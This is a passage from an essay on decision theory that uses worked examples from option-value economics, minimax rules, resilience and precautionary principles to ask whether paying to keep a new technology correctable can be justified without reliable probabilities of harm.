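Liebert and Schmidt's fear that Collingridge's criteria would block new technologies does not apply when the probability of harm is between one third and 63 per cent. At 40 per cent, the rigid version has an expected loss of 20, while the correctable version has an expected profit of 34 before subtracting the cost of keeping it correctable. If that cost is below 34, the technology is worth trying only because it can be stopped.

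### How much depends on detection

With a perfect warning, the company would save 180 in every harmful case and never shut down by mistake. At a 10 per cent probability of harm, correctability would then be worth 18, twice its value with the imperfect warning.

Now suppose that the monitors still catch 80 per cent of the harms they look for, but half of all harms are of a kind that nobody thought to look for. Overall they catch 40 per cent. The gain before the price becomes

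$$0.4 \times 180\,p - 6(1-p) = 78p - 6$$

Halving the share of harms caught cuts the option's value by four fifths, from 9 to 1.8, when the probability of harm is 10 per cent. The value falls by more than half because false alarms cost as much as before. The break-even probability for a free option rises from 4 per cent to 7.7 per cent.

Late warnings can reduce the value of correctability as much as missed ones. If the monitors catch 80 per cent of harms but raise the alarm only after half of the avoidable damage has happened, a true alarm saves 90 instead of 180, and correctability is again worth 1.8. More frequent false alarms reduce its value even more. If the warning sounds for 20 per cent of harmless technologies instead of 5 per cent, correctability is worth nothing at a 10 per cent probability of harm, even if the monitors still catch 80 per cent of harms. How often real warnings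 fail in these ways is an empirical question, but any argument for correctability already depends on some assumption about the answer.

The break-even formula can be written for any case. Let $h$ be the share of harms that the warning catches and $f$ the share of harmless cases in which it sounds. Let $L$ be what a justified shutdown saves and $G$ what a mistaken one costs. Then

$$p^{*}=\frac{c+fG}{hL+fG}$$

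This holds as long as the rigid version would otherwise be worth building. It separates two sorts of accuracy that Croy's phrase combines. The company has to estimate the probability of harm, $p$, before it builds anything. It also has to guess the quality of detection, $h$ and $f$, before it can decide what the correctable version is worth, although the monitors won't be at work until years later. Better detection lowers the probability of harm needed to make correctability worthwhile, so mediocre detection can be enough if harm is likely. If nobody could ever detect the harm, $h$ would equal $f$, because the warning would sound as often for harmless technologies as for harmful ones. In the example, heeding such a warning would lose money at every probability below 40 per cent, and above that the company should not be building at all.

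$L$ reflects the severity of the harm. If the harmful outcome were a loss of 2,000 instead of 200, the break-even probability at a price of 9 would fall from 10 per cent to a little under 1 per cent. People who agree on how likely harm is may therefore disagree about correctability only because they differ on how severe the harm would be.

### How rough can the estimate be?

Suppose that the company's experts can say only that harm is between 8 and 25 per cent likely. Correctability is then worth at least 6 and at most 31.5. The company should pay for it if the price is 5 and refuse if the price is 40, wherever in that range the true probability lies. It needs a better estimate only if the price is between 6 and 31.5, which happens less often the cheaper correctability is.

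Paying for correctability can therefore be worthwhile even when the prediction is rough, or when it is that the technology will probably be safe. Croy wrote that only arguments showing that mistakes "will or probably will" be severe enough could justify the investment. But if the probability of harm is 10 per cent, the ability to stop is worth buying at any price below 9, even though nine companies in ten will turn out not to need it. Croy was right if he meant only that the expected saving must exceed the price, but his wording requires harm to be probable, which is a much higher standard.

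### Quasi-option value

Economists had worked on a closely related problem before Collingridge published his theory. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) criticized studies of pollution for treating uncertain damage as certain. They considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows what it would be worth if left alone. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

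The standard cost-benefit rule is to develop land if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. Arrow and Fisher showed that this rule is biased towards development if development is irreversible and people will learn more later. A planner who preserves the land can decide next year using what has been learned since, and developing it now gives up that chance. Economists call the value of that future learning, given that the land is preserved, quasi-option value.

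Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, worked through a version with only two possible outcomes. The planner knows what development will yield next year, $D$. Preservation will turn out to be worth either less than that or more, and the planner will find out which before next year's decision. Let $q$ be the probability that it is worth more, $P$ its value in that case, and $a$ the factor that converts next year's money into today's. Then the planner should develop now only if this year's net benefit from doing so is greater than

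$$a\,q\,(P-D)$$

This is the probability of regretting the development, multiplied by the size of the regret and discounted by a year. Apart from the discounting, it has the same form as $180p$, the value of being able to stop when warnings are perfect. Graham-Tomasi also points out that if people could never find out that a decision was wrong, the prospect of learning would not affect their choice, and the information would be worth nothing. This case corresponds to a harm that nobody can detect.

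*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) applies the idea to a wild perennial relative of maize found in Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use the plant to produce a crop that farmers would not have to replant every year, but developing its habitat would have destroyed that chance. Fisher and Hanemann assumed that preservation had a 25 per cent chance of yielding any benefit, worth at most $6.82 billion, and that development had a 90 per cent chance, worth at most $7 billion. The expected future benefit of development was therefore about four times that of preservation ($3.1 billion against $0.76 billion). The option value was still $328 million, so a planner should have developed the site only if the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

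The 25 per cent figure was an assumption. Fisher and Hanemann acknowledged that researchers would ordinarily have to survey an area and make "some guesses" about the probabilities. They also admitted to cheating a little, because they already knew the plant existed.

Few people have estimated quasi-option values for actual decisions. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of guidance on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests are worth to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents implicitly demanded compensation for giving up a year in which to learn more, equal to over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement. These results are too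 few and too different to support a general rule about how large quasi-option values are.

### The option to wait and the option to stop

Quasi-option value is an argument for waiting, whereas the company in the example goes ahead and keeps the ability to stop. Collingridge's advice to keep options open covers both, but they have opposite effects on the decision to invest now. Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, explain the difference using financial options. A firm that can invest later holds a call option, a right to buy. Investing now uses up that right, so the firm has a reason to hold back. A firm that can pull out of an investment holds a put option, a right to sell, which makes it readier to invest. Abel, Dixit and colleagues found the same opposing effects in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*.

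A put option has value only if the firm might want to use it. Its value also depends on how much the firm would recover by pulling out. Dixit and Pindyck point out that a steelmaker wants to sell a steel plant when the steel market is depressed, which is when nobody will pay much for one. The owners of a technology that has just turned out to be harmful could have the same difficulty. If so, shutting down would lose more than the assumed 20, and correctability would be worth less than that assumption implies.

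The cases also differ in how people learn. Fisher and Hanemann assume that the planner learns the same amount whether or not anyone develops the land, because research on wild species does not require clearing their habitat. In the company's case, the warning comes from running the technology, as it would for most of the harms that concerned Collingridge. When people can learn only by going ahead, the argument for holding back can fail.

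### Two measures of the value of waiting

Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* is the best-known treatment of such options. Its measure of option value differs from quasi-option value, and the difference affects how much flexibility is worth paying for.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent. If the firm builds today, its expected revenue is worth $1,100, so its expected profit is $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit is $386 in today's money. Waiting is better by $86, even though building today would be profitable.

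Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, provides definitions that break this figure into its parts. (The amounts here are rounded to the nearest dollar, so some sums are a dollar out.) Suppose first that the firm waits a year but learns nothing and builds anyway. It makes the same $300 a year late, which is worth $273 today. Traeger calls this the simple option value. Now let the firm see the new price before it builds. Half the time it avoids paying $800 for a factory worth $550, and that saving is worth $114 today. This is the quasi-option value. Writing NPV for the net present value of building today ($300), QOV for the quasi-option value and SOV for the simple option value, Traeger's rule is to build today only if

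$$NPV > QOV + SOV$$

The right-hand side comes to $386, so the firm should wait.

Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the firm's best expected payoff if it can wait and learn, minus its best expected payoff if it must decide now or never. In the widget example, that is $386 − $300 = $86, and the rule is to wait whenever the value is positive. Economists at first confused this measure with the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option value. A paper published in 2000 argued that the two were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate showed in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* that they are not. In the example, the information is worth $114 and the delay costs $27, and Dixit and Pindyck's figure is the difference, apart from rounding.

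If the factory costs only $600, building today makes $500 and waiting is worth $477, so the firm should build. Pindyck calculates that building now is better if the factory costs less than $642. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is zero at a cost of $600, but the quasi-option value is still $23, because a firm that waited would learn something useful. A positive quasi-option value therefore does not show that anyone should keep the option open.

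*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) generalized the point by showing that the value of information is a lower bound on quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann describe option value as "equal to or greater than" the value of information in the decision as a whole, and *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) had already reported the same relation. In the widget factory example, a firm that expected no news would build the $800 factory today and make $300. A firm that expects news waits and makes $386, so the news is worth $86, which is less than the quasi-option value of $114. For the $600 factory, the news is worth nothing because the firm would build today regardless, but the quasi-option value is $23. Hanemann's result applies to all-or-nothing choices, and he found that some of his conclusions change when people can develop part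 of the land.

The gap arises because quasi-option value compares waiting with news to waiting without news, but a firm without news might not have waited. An advocate who quotes 69 as the value of correctability at a 50 per cent probability of harm makes a similar mistake, by comparing the correctable version with a rigid one that nobody should build. Anyone deciding how much to pay for flexibility should compare it with their best option without it.

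### What the calculations take for granted

All of these methods require probabilities. Fisher and Hanemann's planner knows the current benefits of development and preservation, has a probability distribution for the future benefits, and learns their actual values before the second decision. Traeger makes the same assumption about learning. Graham-Tomasi allows for only partly reliable information, but the planner must then know how reliable it is. Pindyck's firm knows both possible prices, their probabilities and the interest rate. In their 1997 models, Dixit and Pindyck let demand fluctuate at random, but the firm knows how fast demand grows on average and how widely it varies. The company with the warning system needs to know $p$, the payoffs, and its monitors' two error rates.

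Collingridge would call all of these decisions under risk. The economists show how to value flexibility once somebody has supplied the probabilities, but he held that nobody can supply them for new technologies. The OECD's guidance suggests that the framework remains relevant even when the probabilities are unknown, because waiting may reveal them. This is a reason to gather information, but it does not establish how much a developer should pay to be able to act on it.

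The theory therefore supports Croy's main claim, since someone who knows nothing about $p$ or $L$ cannot calculate what correctability is worth.

Croy also complained that Collingridge never connected flexibility with payoffs. Arrow and Fisher had done so six years before *The Social Control of Technology*, and their approach deals with another of Croy's objections. He argued that maximising the number of options makes no sense, because every decision closes some and opens others, and the number is always practically infinite. He thought the aim should be to have desirable options. An option adds value in proportion to how likely it is that somebody would choose to use it and how much it would then help, so option value does not depend on the number of options. This idea of value is close to the "versatility" that Croy preferred to flexibility.

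But he overstated how accurate the prediction has to be. When correctability is cheap, the break-even probability of harm may be only a few per cent, and the track record of similar technologies could often show whether the risk is higher than that. The developers of a new solvent, for example, could look up how often earlier solvents had turned out to be toxic.

The detection rate may be harder to estimate than the probability of harm. The developers can test how well their monitors detect known kinds of poisoning, but not how well they would detect an effect that nobody has thought of. They might therefore be unable to tell whether the monitors would detect 80 per cent of harms or 40 per cent.

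For a technology with no close relatives, even the probability of harm may be impossible to estimate reliably. If experts' estimates range from 1 to 50 per cent, correctability is worth somewhere between 0 and 44, and the calculation cannot show whether a price of 10 is too high.

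## Can correctability be justified without probabilities?

A company whose experts put the probability of harm anywhere between 1 and 50 per cent could still choose by a rule that uses no probabilities. Two of the best known, maximin and minimax regret, are easy to apply to the choice between a rigid and a correctable version of a technology. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the warning is perfect, so that the company shuts down the correctable version if it is harmful and never otherwise. With $c$ as the price of correctability, the payoffs in millions of dollars are:

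| | Technology harmless | Technology harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid version | 100 | −200 |
| Correctable version | 100 − $c$ | −20 − $c$ |

Under maximin, a company picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. At worst, the rigid version loses 200 and the correctable version loses 20 + $c$, so the company buys correctability whenever its cost $c$ is below 180. That limit is far too high. At a price of 150, the correctable version loses money even if the technology is harmless, but a company following maximin would still choose it.

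Minimax regret is a less extreme rule. It chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the amount by which a company's outcome falls short of the best it could have had in the same circumstances. If the technology proves harmless, a company that bought correctability regrets the $c$ it spent. If it proves harmful, a company that built the rigid version regrets the 180 − $c$ it could have saved. The first regret is smaller when $c$ is below 90, so the company will pay at most 90 for correctability.

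An expected-value calculation gives the same limit of 90 when the chance of harm is 50 per cent. A company that uses minimax regret because it does not know the probability therefore acts as if the chance were 50 per cent. That is pessimistic for most technologies, and a company that believed it would not consider building the rigid version, which would lose 50 on average.

Both results change if the company can also choose to develop nothing, for a payoff of 0 whether or not the technology is harmful. Under maximin, the company rejects the technology altogether, because even free correctability leaves a possible loss of 20. Under minimax regret, the largest regret is 100 for developing nothing (the profit forgone if the technology was harmless) and 20 + $c$ for the correctable version. The most the company will pay for correctability therefore falls from 90 to 80, where the two regrets are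 equal.

Even 80 is too much to pay, because correctability with a perfect warning is worth at most 60 at any probability of harm. Above that price, either the rigid version or developing nothing does better on average. Suppose that the price is 70 and the company has ten sites for the same technology. Correctable plants at all ten would earn 300 if the technology is harmless and lose 900 if it is harmful. Rigid plants at four sites, with the other six left empty, would earn 400 or lose 800. The second plan is better in both cases, but a company that applied minimax regret to each site separately would build the ten correctable plants.

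Imperfect warnings cause more trouble for these rules. If the monitors can miss a harm, the correctable version's worst outcome is a loss of 200 + $c$, which is worse than the rigid version's, so a company following maximin would pay nothing for correctability. If the monitors can also raise false alarms, the limit under minimax regret falls from 90 to 30 when the only alternative is the rigid version. Neither rule depends on how often anything happens, so these figures are the same whether the monitors miss one harm in five or one in a million.

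Both rules also require knowing the size of the harm. If the harmful outcome were a loss of 2,000 instead of 200, the original limits of 180 and 90 would rise to 1,980 and 990. Nobody could fill in the right-hand column for an unimagined harm.

Economists often call a situation without known probabilities Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from calculable risk in 1921. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* grants that maximin is tempting in such cases but finds serious problems with it when eliminating the worst case would impose high risks and costs, forgo large benefits or create uncertain risks of its own. For example, the company that avoids a possible loss of 20 by developing nothing also forgoes a possible profit of 100.

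### Learning from similar decisions

Collingridge could also have replied by looking at the kind of technology instead of its particular effects. As Genus and Stirling read him, people can avoid big mistakes by knowing about "a class of similar decisions", even if they know little about how the new technology will work in practice. His signs of inflexibility, such as long lead times and large units, make this practical because an engineer can identify them from a design.

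The signs are good evidence of how much a mistake would cost. A utility that orders one large power station has more to lose than one that builds small stations as demand grows.

But the signs do not show how often such commitments turn out to be mistakes, and a planner needs to know that to judge whether flexibility is worth its price. If the small stations in the earlier example could only either cost $200 million more or save $280 million, they would be cheaper on average only if growth had more than a 42 per cent chance of stopping early. A planner could roughly estimate that chance from the record of past demand forecasts, but the estimate would be a prediction.

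So this reply partly amounts to predicting from a track record. Croy would have had little reason to object, since he thought that experience often eventually lets people reliably predict the dangers of technological failure.

The record also has to be representative. Besides nuclear power and the space shuttle, Collingridge's case studies included system-built high-rise housing and large irrigation schemes in developing countries. If he chose them because they had gone wrong, they can show how inflexible technologies fail but not how often. To estimate how often, he would also have needed to study large, slow and expensive projects that worked, such as London's Victorian sewers.

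### Preparing without knowing the future

In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argues that responsible innovation doesn't require even tentative knowledge of the future. People can prepare for events without forecasting them. Firefighters train for an aircraft hitting a nuclear power station, and pilots practise engine failure in a thunderstorm, without expecting either on a particular day. He thinks trying too hard to picture the future can even make people less alert. For example, policy makers expected the latest science to determine the future energy mix, so fracking, which was not a new idea, surprised them.

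Nordmann's argument depends on distinguishing two meanings of "the future". The first is a continuation of the world as we know it, in which aircraft crash and sea levels keep rising. The second is a world that new technologies have transformed, along with the values of the people living in it. He considers it incoherent to try to anticipate the second kind of future, and paternalistic to judge its technologies by present values.

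In an earlier paper, *A forensics of wishing*, Nordmann (2010) applied a similar argument to Collingridge's dilemma. Assessors who search for the right moment to intervene are looking for a time when they know enough about distant outcomes to control them, and he thinks there is no such time. Societies deal with problems by trying something, observing the effects and adjusting. He acknowledges that Collingridge did not propose to escape the dilemma through knowledge of the future.

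This is a reasonable case against detailed scenarios of transformed societies, but Croy's argument does not depend on them. Nordmann says that firefighters and pilots know what to prepare for because similar emergencies have happened before, and he wants judgements of what can plausibly happen to draw on experience, precedent and history. His approach therefore also relies on the track record. He also leaves open how much preparation is worthwhile. A fire brigade with a limited budget has to decide how many days to train for aircraft crashes and how many for kitchen fires, which it can hardly do without some idea of how often each occurs.

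His point about changing values is a problem for decision rules as well as for forecasting. Maximin and minimax regret don't need the probability of a harm, but they do need its size, and people may later disagree about whether something was a harm at all. Someone in 1908 who foresaw that children would no longer play in most city streets might have thought it an intolerable loss, but many people who grew up with cars hardly notice it. A developer who pays for correctability today gives a future public the ability to correct what it considers a mistake. That is a reason to value correctability that doesn't depend on today's list of harms, though it doesn't show how much correctability is worth.

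### Resilience instead of anticipation

Collingridge wanted to make individual technologies easy to correct, while the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wanted to make whole societies good at recovering. Both started from the weakness of prediction. Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts anticipation, which means identifying dangers beforehand and preventing them, with resilience, which means learning from errors after they happen and recovering from them.

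Wildavsky and Wildavsky's encyclopedia article *Risk and Safety* compares two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation requires knowing what the harm will be like, how probable it is and what would prevent it. Resilience requires general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, energy and organisational capacity, that people can use on problems nobody foresaw. It therefore takes "much less predictive capacity but much more growth".

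Wildavsky preferred resilience to anticipation unless people could predict a change well and also knew what to do about it, according to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the sociologist James Short's (1990) review of the book and several others. Officials who can see a danger coming but do not know how to prevent it may make matters worse, and will have spent money that could have helped them recover.

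Wildavsky's argument gives no clear support to paying extra for a correctable technology, even though he shared Collingridge's belief in trial and error, because the money could go into society's general resources instead. Suppose that a correctable design costs $10 million more and would save $180 million if a particular harm appeared in ten years. Invested at 5 per cent, the $10 million would grow to about $16 million by then, which people could spend on any problem that arose. On average, the correctable design is the better use of the money only if the harm is more than about 9 per cent likely, so applying Wildavsky's argument still requires a probability.

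Wildavsky's own account of how to mix the two strategies also involves prediction. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) conceded that leaving everything to resilience would overload people's ability to respond. He proposed guarding against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils and dealing with the others as they occurred. Picking out the most likely evils requires some idea of their likelihood, though a rough ranking may be enough.

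He recommended a variety of energy sources. He considered solar power highly desirable because its units are small and need no central coordination, but he thought it could be vulnerable to a change in climate or to a sudden need for large bursts of power, which nuclear stations could meet. He would have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry. This policy is similar to Croy's varied set of paths, some of them correctable.

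The letter also describes how safety spending could reduce flexibility. Guarding against every conceivable risk raises costs until small producers can no longer compete. Production then moves into a few large organisations, innovation slows, and an unexpected failure does more damage because so much depends on each organisation. Wildavsky offered no figures for this, but where it happens, a regulator who insists on expensive safeguards for every plant could end up with the large units Collingridge wanted to avoid.

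In his book Wildavsky went further and argued that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers, because societies had become safer even as new hazards appeared. Short thinks this goes too far. Many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, and he credits much of the improvement in health to such discoveries and to monitoring, in which governments played an active part. We also can't infer much about any one technology from a good average, or conclude that the next error will be tolerable because a long run of earlier ones were.

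Short also objects that Wildavsky's totals don't show who is harmed. People harmed by someone else's experiment may not share in the wealth it creates, and companies often have short-term reasons not to look for errors or admit them. Resilience works best when, as Wildavsky put it, people sample the unknown "in small doses". People can't learn this way from damage that builds up unnoticed to a point of no return, as Short fears could happen to the biosphere.

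If nobody knows anything about a threat, resilience has no advantage. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* points out that resilience is then as impossible to analyse as risk. Such complete ignorance is rare. Venetians during the Black Death knew that something was spreading a disease, although they did not know it was a bacterium. The paper considers risk and resilience approaches about equally suitable for poorly understood threats, but finds resilience less suited to some of them, including superintelligent AI.

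### Precaution against the worst harms

Precautionary principles are another attempt to justify acting before the evidence is complete. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the version that governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". This version does not answer Croy's question, because a government cannot know whether a measure is cost-effective without estimating what it will prevent.

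San Francisco enacted similar wording in 2003 but left out "cost-effective". Wildavsky and Wildavsky complain that supporters of such principles assume, when they should prove, that the regulation will do more for health than its alternative. Regulation costs money, and richer people tend to live longer, so an expensive rule with a tiny benefit might shorten lives overall. This is a strong objection to a principle that ignores costs, but a much weaker one to paying a modest amount to be able to stop something later.

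The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed narrower principles, including one for irreversible harm. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that when regulators do not know how large or how likely such a harm is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. This is very close to paying for correctability. He draws on standard option theory, but regulators who lack probabilities still have to decide how much to pay. They also need a warning before the harm becomes permanent, because stopping a factory will not bring back a species it has already wiped out.

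Sunstein's other principle favours special precautions against the worst case when the possible harm is catastrophic. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) bases this on three claims: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later, and risk differs from uncertainty. Only the third is relevant to deciding what to do without probabilities. The first is a reason to do the expected-value calculation properly, and the second would apply even if everybody knew the odds.

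Any precautionary principle also needs some way to exclude fanciful dangers. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing principle* discusses a strong version that requires "a certain threshold of scientific plausibility", so a risk does not qualify merely because someone, somewhere, thinks it should be taken seriously. The threshold is minimal, and any risk that passes it creates a presumption in favour of strict regulation.

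A plausibility threshold is itself a rough judgement of probability. Experts can apply one more easily than they can estimate a probability, but regulators who rely on it treat a risk that barely passes the same as one that is nearly certain. If they count a one-in-a-thousand chance as plausible, then with a perfect warning and the payoffs used above, correctability is worth 180 × 0.001 = 0.18, and a company required to pay 9 for it would pay fifty times its value. If the harm were 20,000 instead of 200, correctability would be worth about 20, and paying 9 would be sensible. This is a good reason to limit precaution to very large harms, as Sunstein does, because a crude judgement of probability is then less likely to lead to paying too much. That limit works only if people can tell in advance which technologies might do that much damage.

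### Plans that work in many scenarios

Planners call a situation deeply uncertain when they cannot agree on probabilities, or even on how the system works. They test each plan against many scenarios, look for one that does acceptably in most of them rather than best under a single forecast, and study the conditions in which it fails. *Control in Crisis*, in Issues in Science and Technology (2020), names climate change and infrastructure as areas where practitioners have adopted this approach.

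To apply this to the company, suppose the monitors have the same error rates as in the original example and correctability costs 9. Nobody knows whether harm is 2, 10 or 30 per cent likely, or whether it would cost 200 or 2,000. The table gives the average profit in each of the six scenarios.

| Probability of harm | Loss if harmful | Rigid version | Correctable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 94 | 82 |
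| 10% | 200 | 70 | 70 |
| 30% | 200 | 10 | 40 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 58 | 75 |
| 10% | 2,000 | −110 | 34 |
| 30% | 2,000 | −530 | −68 |

The correctable version makes money in five scenarios and the rigid version in four. The correctable version is never more than 12 worse than the rigid one, and it can be 462 better. People who disagree about which scenario is realistic could still agree to choose the correctable version without first settling on a probability. This seems the best reply to Croy, because it shows how far a decision depends on the missing knowledge.

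Croy's demand applies again to the choice of scenarios. Without the three rows in which harm costs 2,000, the correctable version is 12 worse in one case, level in another and 30 better in the third, so the argument for it is much weaker. Somebody had to judge that a loss of 2,000 was plausible enough to include. Counting the scenarios in which a plan succeeds also gives every scenario equal weight, as if all were equally likely. And the result depends on what counts as acceptable. If the company's standard is to avoid an expected loss in every scenario, it should develop nothing.

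Models can hide these judgements. One contributor to *Control in Crisis* thinks simulations give people more control when they reveal a possible tipping point, but give a false sense of certainty when people forget that the results are only probabilities.

The Environment Agency's 2012 plan for tidal flooding in London put planning for many futures into practice. The planners assumed that the sea would rise by 90 centimetres by 2100 but designed the plan to cope with as much as 2.7 metres. They set out a sequence of measures, from raising walls to building a new barrier, and they monitor the estuary so that they can bring each measure forward or delay it. They concluded that the Thames Barrier, designed to last until 2030, could protect the city until about 2070. London could therefore postpone choosing an expensive replacement until planners knew more about sea-level rise.

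These conditions were unusually favourable. Sea level changes slowly, gauges measure it well, and it belongs to what Nordmann would call the world as we know it. The planners knew that rising water was the hazard, even though they did not know how fast it would rise. A planner in 1908 could have tested rules for motor cars against many scenarios of dust, accidents and a shortage of army horses, and found rules that did well in all of them but did nothing to reduce exhaust fumes.

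## When does the prospect of learning favour holding back, and when going ahead?

London could put off choosing a new barrier because its planners would learn more about sea-level rise while they waited. Arrow and Fisher's analysis of wild land, like Henry's in the same year, also supports waiting. If development is irreversible and people will know more about its costs later, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for holding back. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

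The prospect of learning favours holding back when the planner must develop all of the land or none, because news can change the decision only if the land is still undeveloped. The same is true when the planner can develop any share of the land and every hectare brings the same benefit, because developing all or none is then always best.

### When better information means a smaller reserve

The argument can fail when people choose an amount and the benefits do not rise in proportion to it. Suppose a town has 100 units of stored water and cannot replace what it uses today. Tomorrow a drought will hit one of two farms, with equal probability. Each of the first 20 units that reach the affected farm saves $5,000 of crops, and any more saves nothing. Water used today is worth $1,000 a unit.

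If the town will not find out in time which farm needs the water, it has to supply both. Each unit in reserve then has an even chance of going to the right farm, so it is worth $2,500 on average, and the town keeps 40 units. If the town will find out in time, it keeps only 20 units and uses the other 20 today. The prospect of learning therefore leads it to use up more of an irreplaceable resource.

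Now suppose that water used today is worth $3,000 a unit. Without news the town keeps nothing, because $2,500 is less than $3,000. With news it keeps 20 units, each worth $5,000, and the irreversibility effect holds again.

The answer changes because news makes the first 20 units in reserve more valuable and the next 20 worthless. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein published a general condition of this kind. Let $x$ be the reserve, $\pi$ the probability that the first farm is the one in trouble, and $J(x,\pi)$ the best expected benefit tomorrow. In the town's case, in thousands of dollars, an extra unit of reserve is worth

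$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}=\begin{cases}5\max(\pi,\,1-\pi) & \text{if } x<20\\ 5\min(\pi,\,1-\pi) & \text{if } 20<x<40\end{cases}$$

The first expression is convex, meaning that it is lowest at even odds and rises as people become surer either way. The second is concave and is highest at even odds. Epstein proved that if the value of an extra unit is convex in people's beliefs, better information leads them to keep at least as much as they would have with worse information. If the value is concave, better information leads them to keep no more than they would have.

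Epstein applied the condition to several standard problems and concluded that the irreversibility effect often fails. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend it. One of Epstein's cases was a firm that buys machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy less machinery if workers can easily replace machines, and more if they cannot. Epstein counted the larger purchase as a failure of the effect. Narain and colleagues reply that buying more is the flexible choice in that case, because the firm needs plenty of machines to expand when the price is high. Their argument conflicts with Collingridge's, which listed high capital intensity as a sign of inflexibility.

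Narain and colleagues accept another of his cases as a real exception. A household spreads its wealth over three years. Before it divides the money for the last two years, it will learn what return its savings will earn. If it strongly prefers steady spending, the prospect of learning makes it save less in the first year, because it will be able to divide the remainder better. Narain and colleagues consider this a special case, since cost-benefit analysts ordinarily add up the benefits of different years. They may be too confident. The town's benefits also add up this way, and the effect still fails at the lower water price because the reserve has to serve two farms that can each use only so much.

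Provisions for correcting a technology can resemble the town's reserve. An operator who will learn early which part of a plant is failing may need fewer backup systems than one who must prepare for a failure in any part. Good monitoring makes the ability to stop a harmful technology more valuable, but it can also make some other kinds of flexibility unnecessary.

### Precautions can be irreversible too

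A precaution can be irreversible too, because it can commit money that nobody can get back, such as the cost of a filter for a factory that turns out to be harmless. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied how this conflicts with the irreversibility of harm from pollutants that accumulate. The prospect of learning is a reason to pollute less now, in case the damage proves serious and permanent, but also to invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment proves unnecessary. In an earlier model, Kolstad had found that faster learning reduces pollution today if the control policy involves no unrecoverable cost. If part of the cost is unrecoverable, faster learning can raise or lower pollution today.

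*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example in which a government can spend $2 billion to end emissions of a pollutant. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year, and the pollutant decays at 2 per cent a year. In ten years the government will learn whether the annual damage per ton will be $10 or $30 from then on, with equal odds. Acting today has expected benefits of $2.5 billion, which exceed the cost, so the ordinary cost-benefit rule favours acting. But the expected net benefit is $87 million higher if the government waits ten years and acts only if the damage turns out to be high.

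Small changes reverse the answer. A negative figure in the table means that the government should act now.

| Change to the example | Gain from waiting ($ million) |
|---|---|
| None | 87 |
| The pollutant decays at 1 per cent a year | −162 |
| The government can recover 90 per cent of the cost by repealing the policy | −98 |
| Future damage will be $0 or $40 a ton | 506 |

The second and third rows show that which irreversibility dominates depends on how long the damage lasts and how much of the money can be recovered if the precaution was a mistake. Being able to recover less than 62.5 per cent of the cost does not help, because the government would still never repeal the policy, since by then continuing it would be cheaper than letting the pollution resume. Acting now becomes the better choice only when the government can recover about 75 per cent.

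In the last row, the worst outcome is worse, yet the case for waiting is much stronger. If the damage turns out to be high, the government adopts the policy whether or not it waited. It gains from having waited only when the damage turns out to be low and it can save the $2 billion, and the wider range makes that low damage even lower. Ten years of extra emissions still do the same damage on average. Pindyck assumed for this example that damage rises in proportion to the amount of pollution. If ten more years of emissions could push an ecosystem past a point of no return, the greater uncertainty might favour acting at once.

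Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, had already considered a government that can act at any time while the damage from pollution changes unpredictably. With similar figures, a government facing no uncertainty should act once damage reaches $16 a ton. If the damage typically moves by 20 per cent a year, the government should wait until it reaches $32, because adopting a policy commits the government to its whole future cost, while a month's delay adds only a month's pollution. Pindyck acknowledged that the result depends on the policy being hard to undo, and that treating all of its cost as unrecoverable may be extreme.

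Money spent on keeping a technology correctable often cannot be recovered. A developer who pays $10 million extra for a design that is easy to modify does not get the money back if the technology proves harmless. If the developer could add this feature later for about the same money, the prospect of learning is a reason to wait. If it has to be built in from the start, the developer can wait only by delaying the whole technology, and whether that is sensible depends on what the developer would learn in the meantime.

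### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Most of these examples assume that knowledge arrives with time, whatever people do. For many technologies this is only partly true. Toxicologists could study lead without putting it in every car's petrol, but nobody could have found out how cars would change social life without people driving them.

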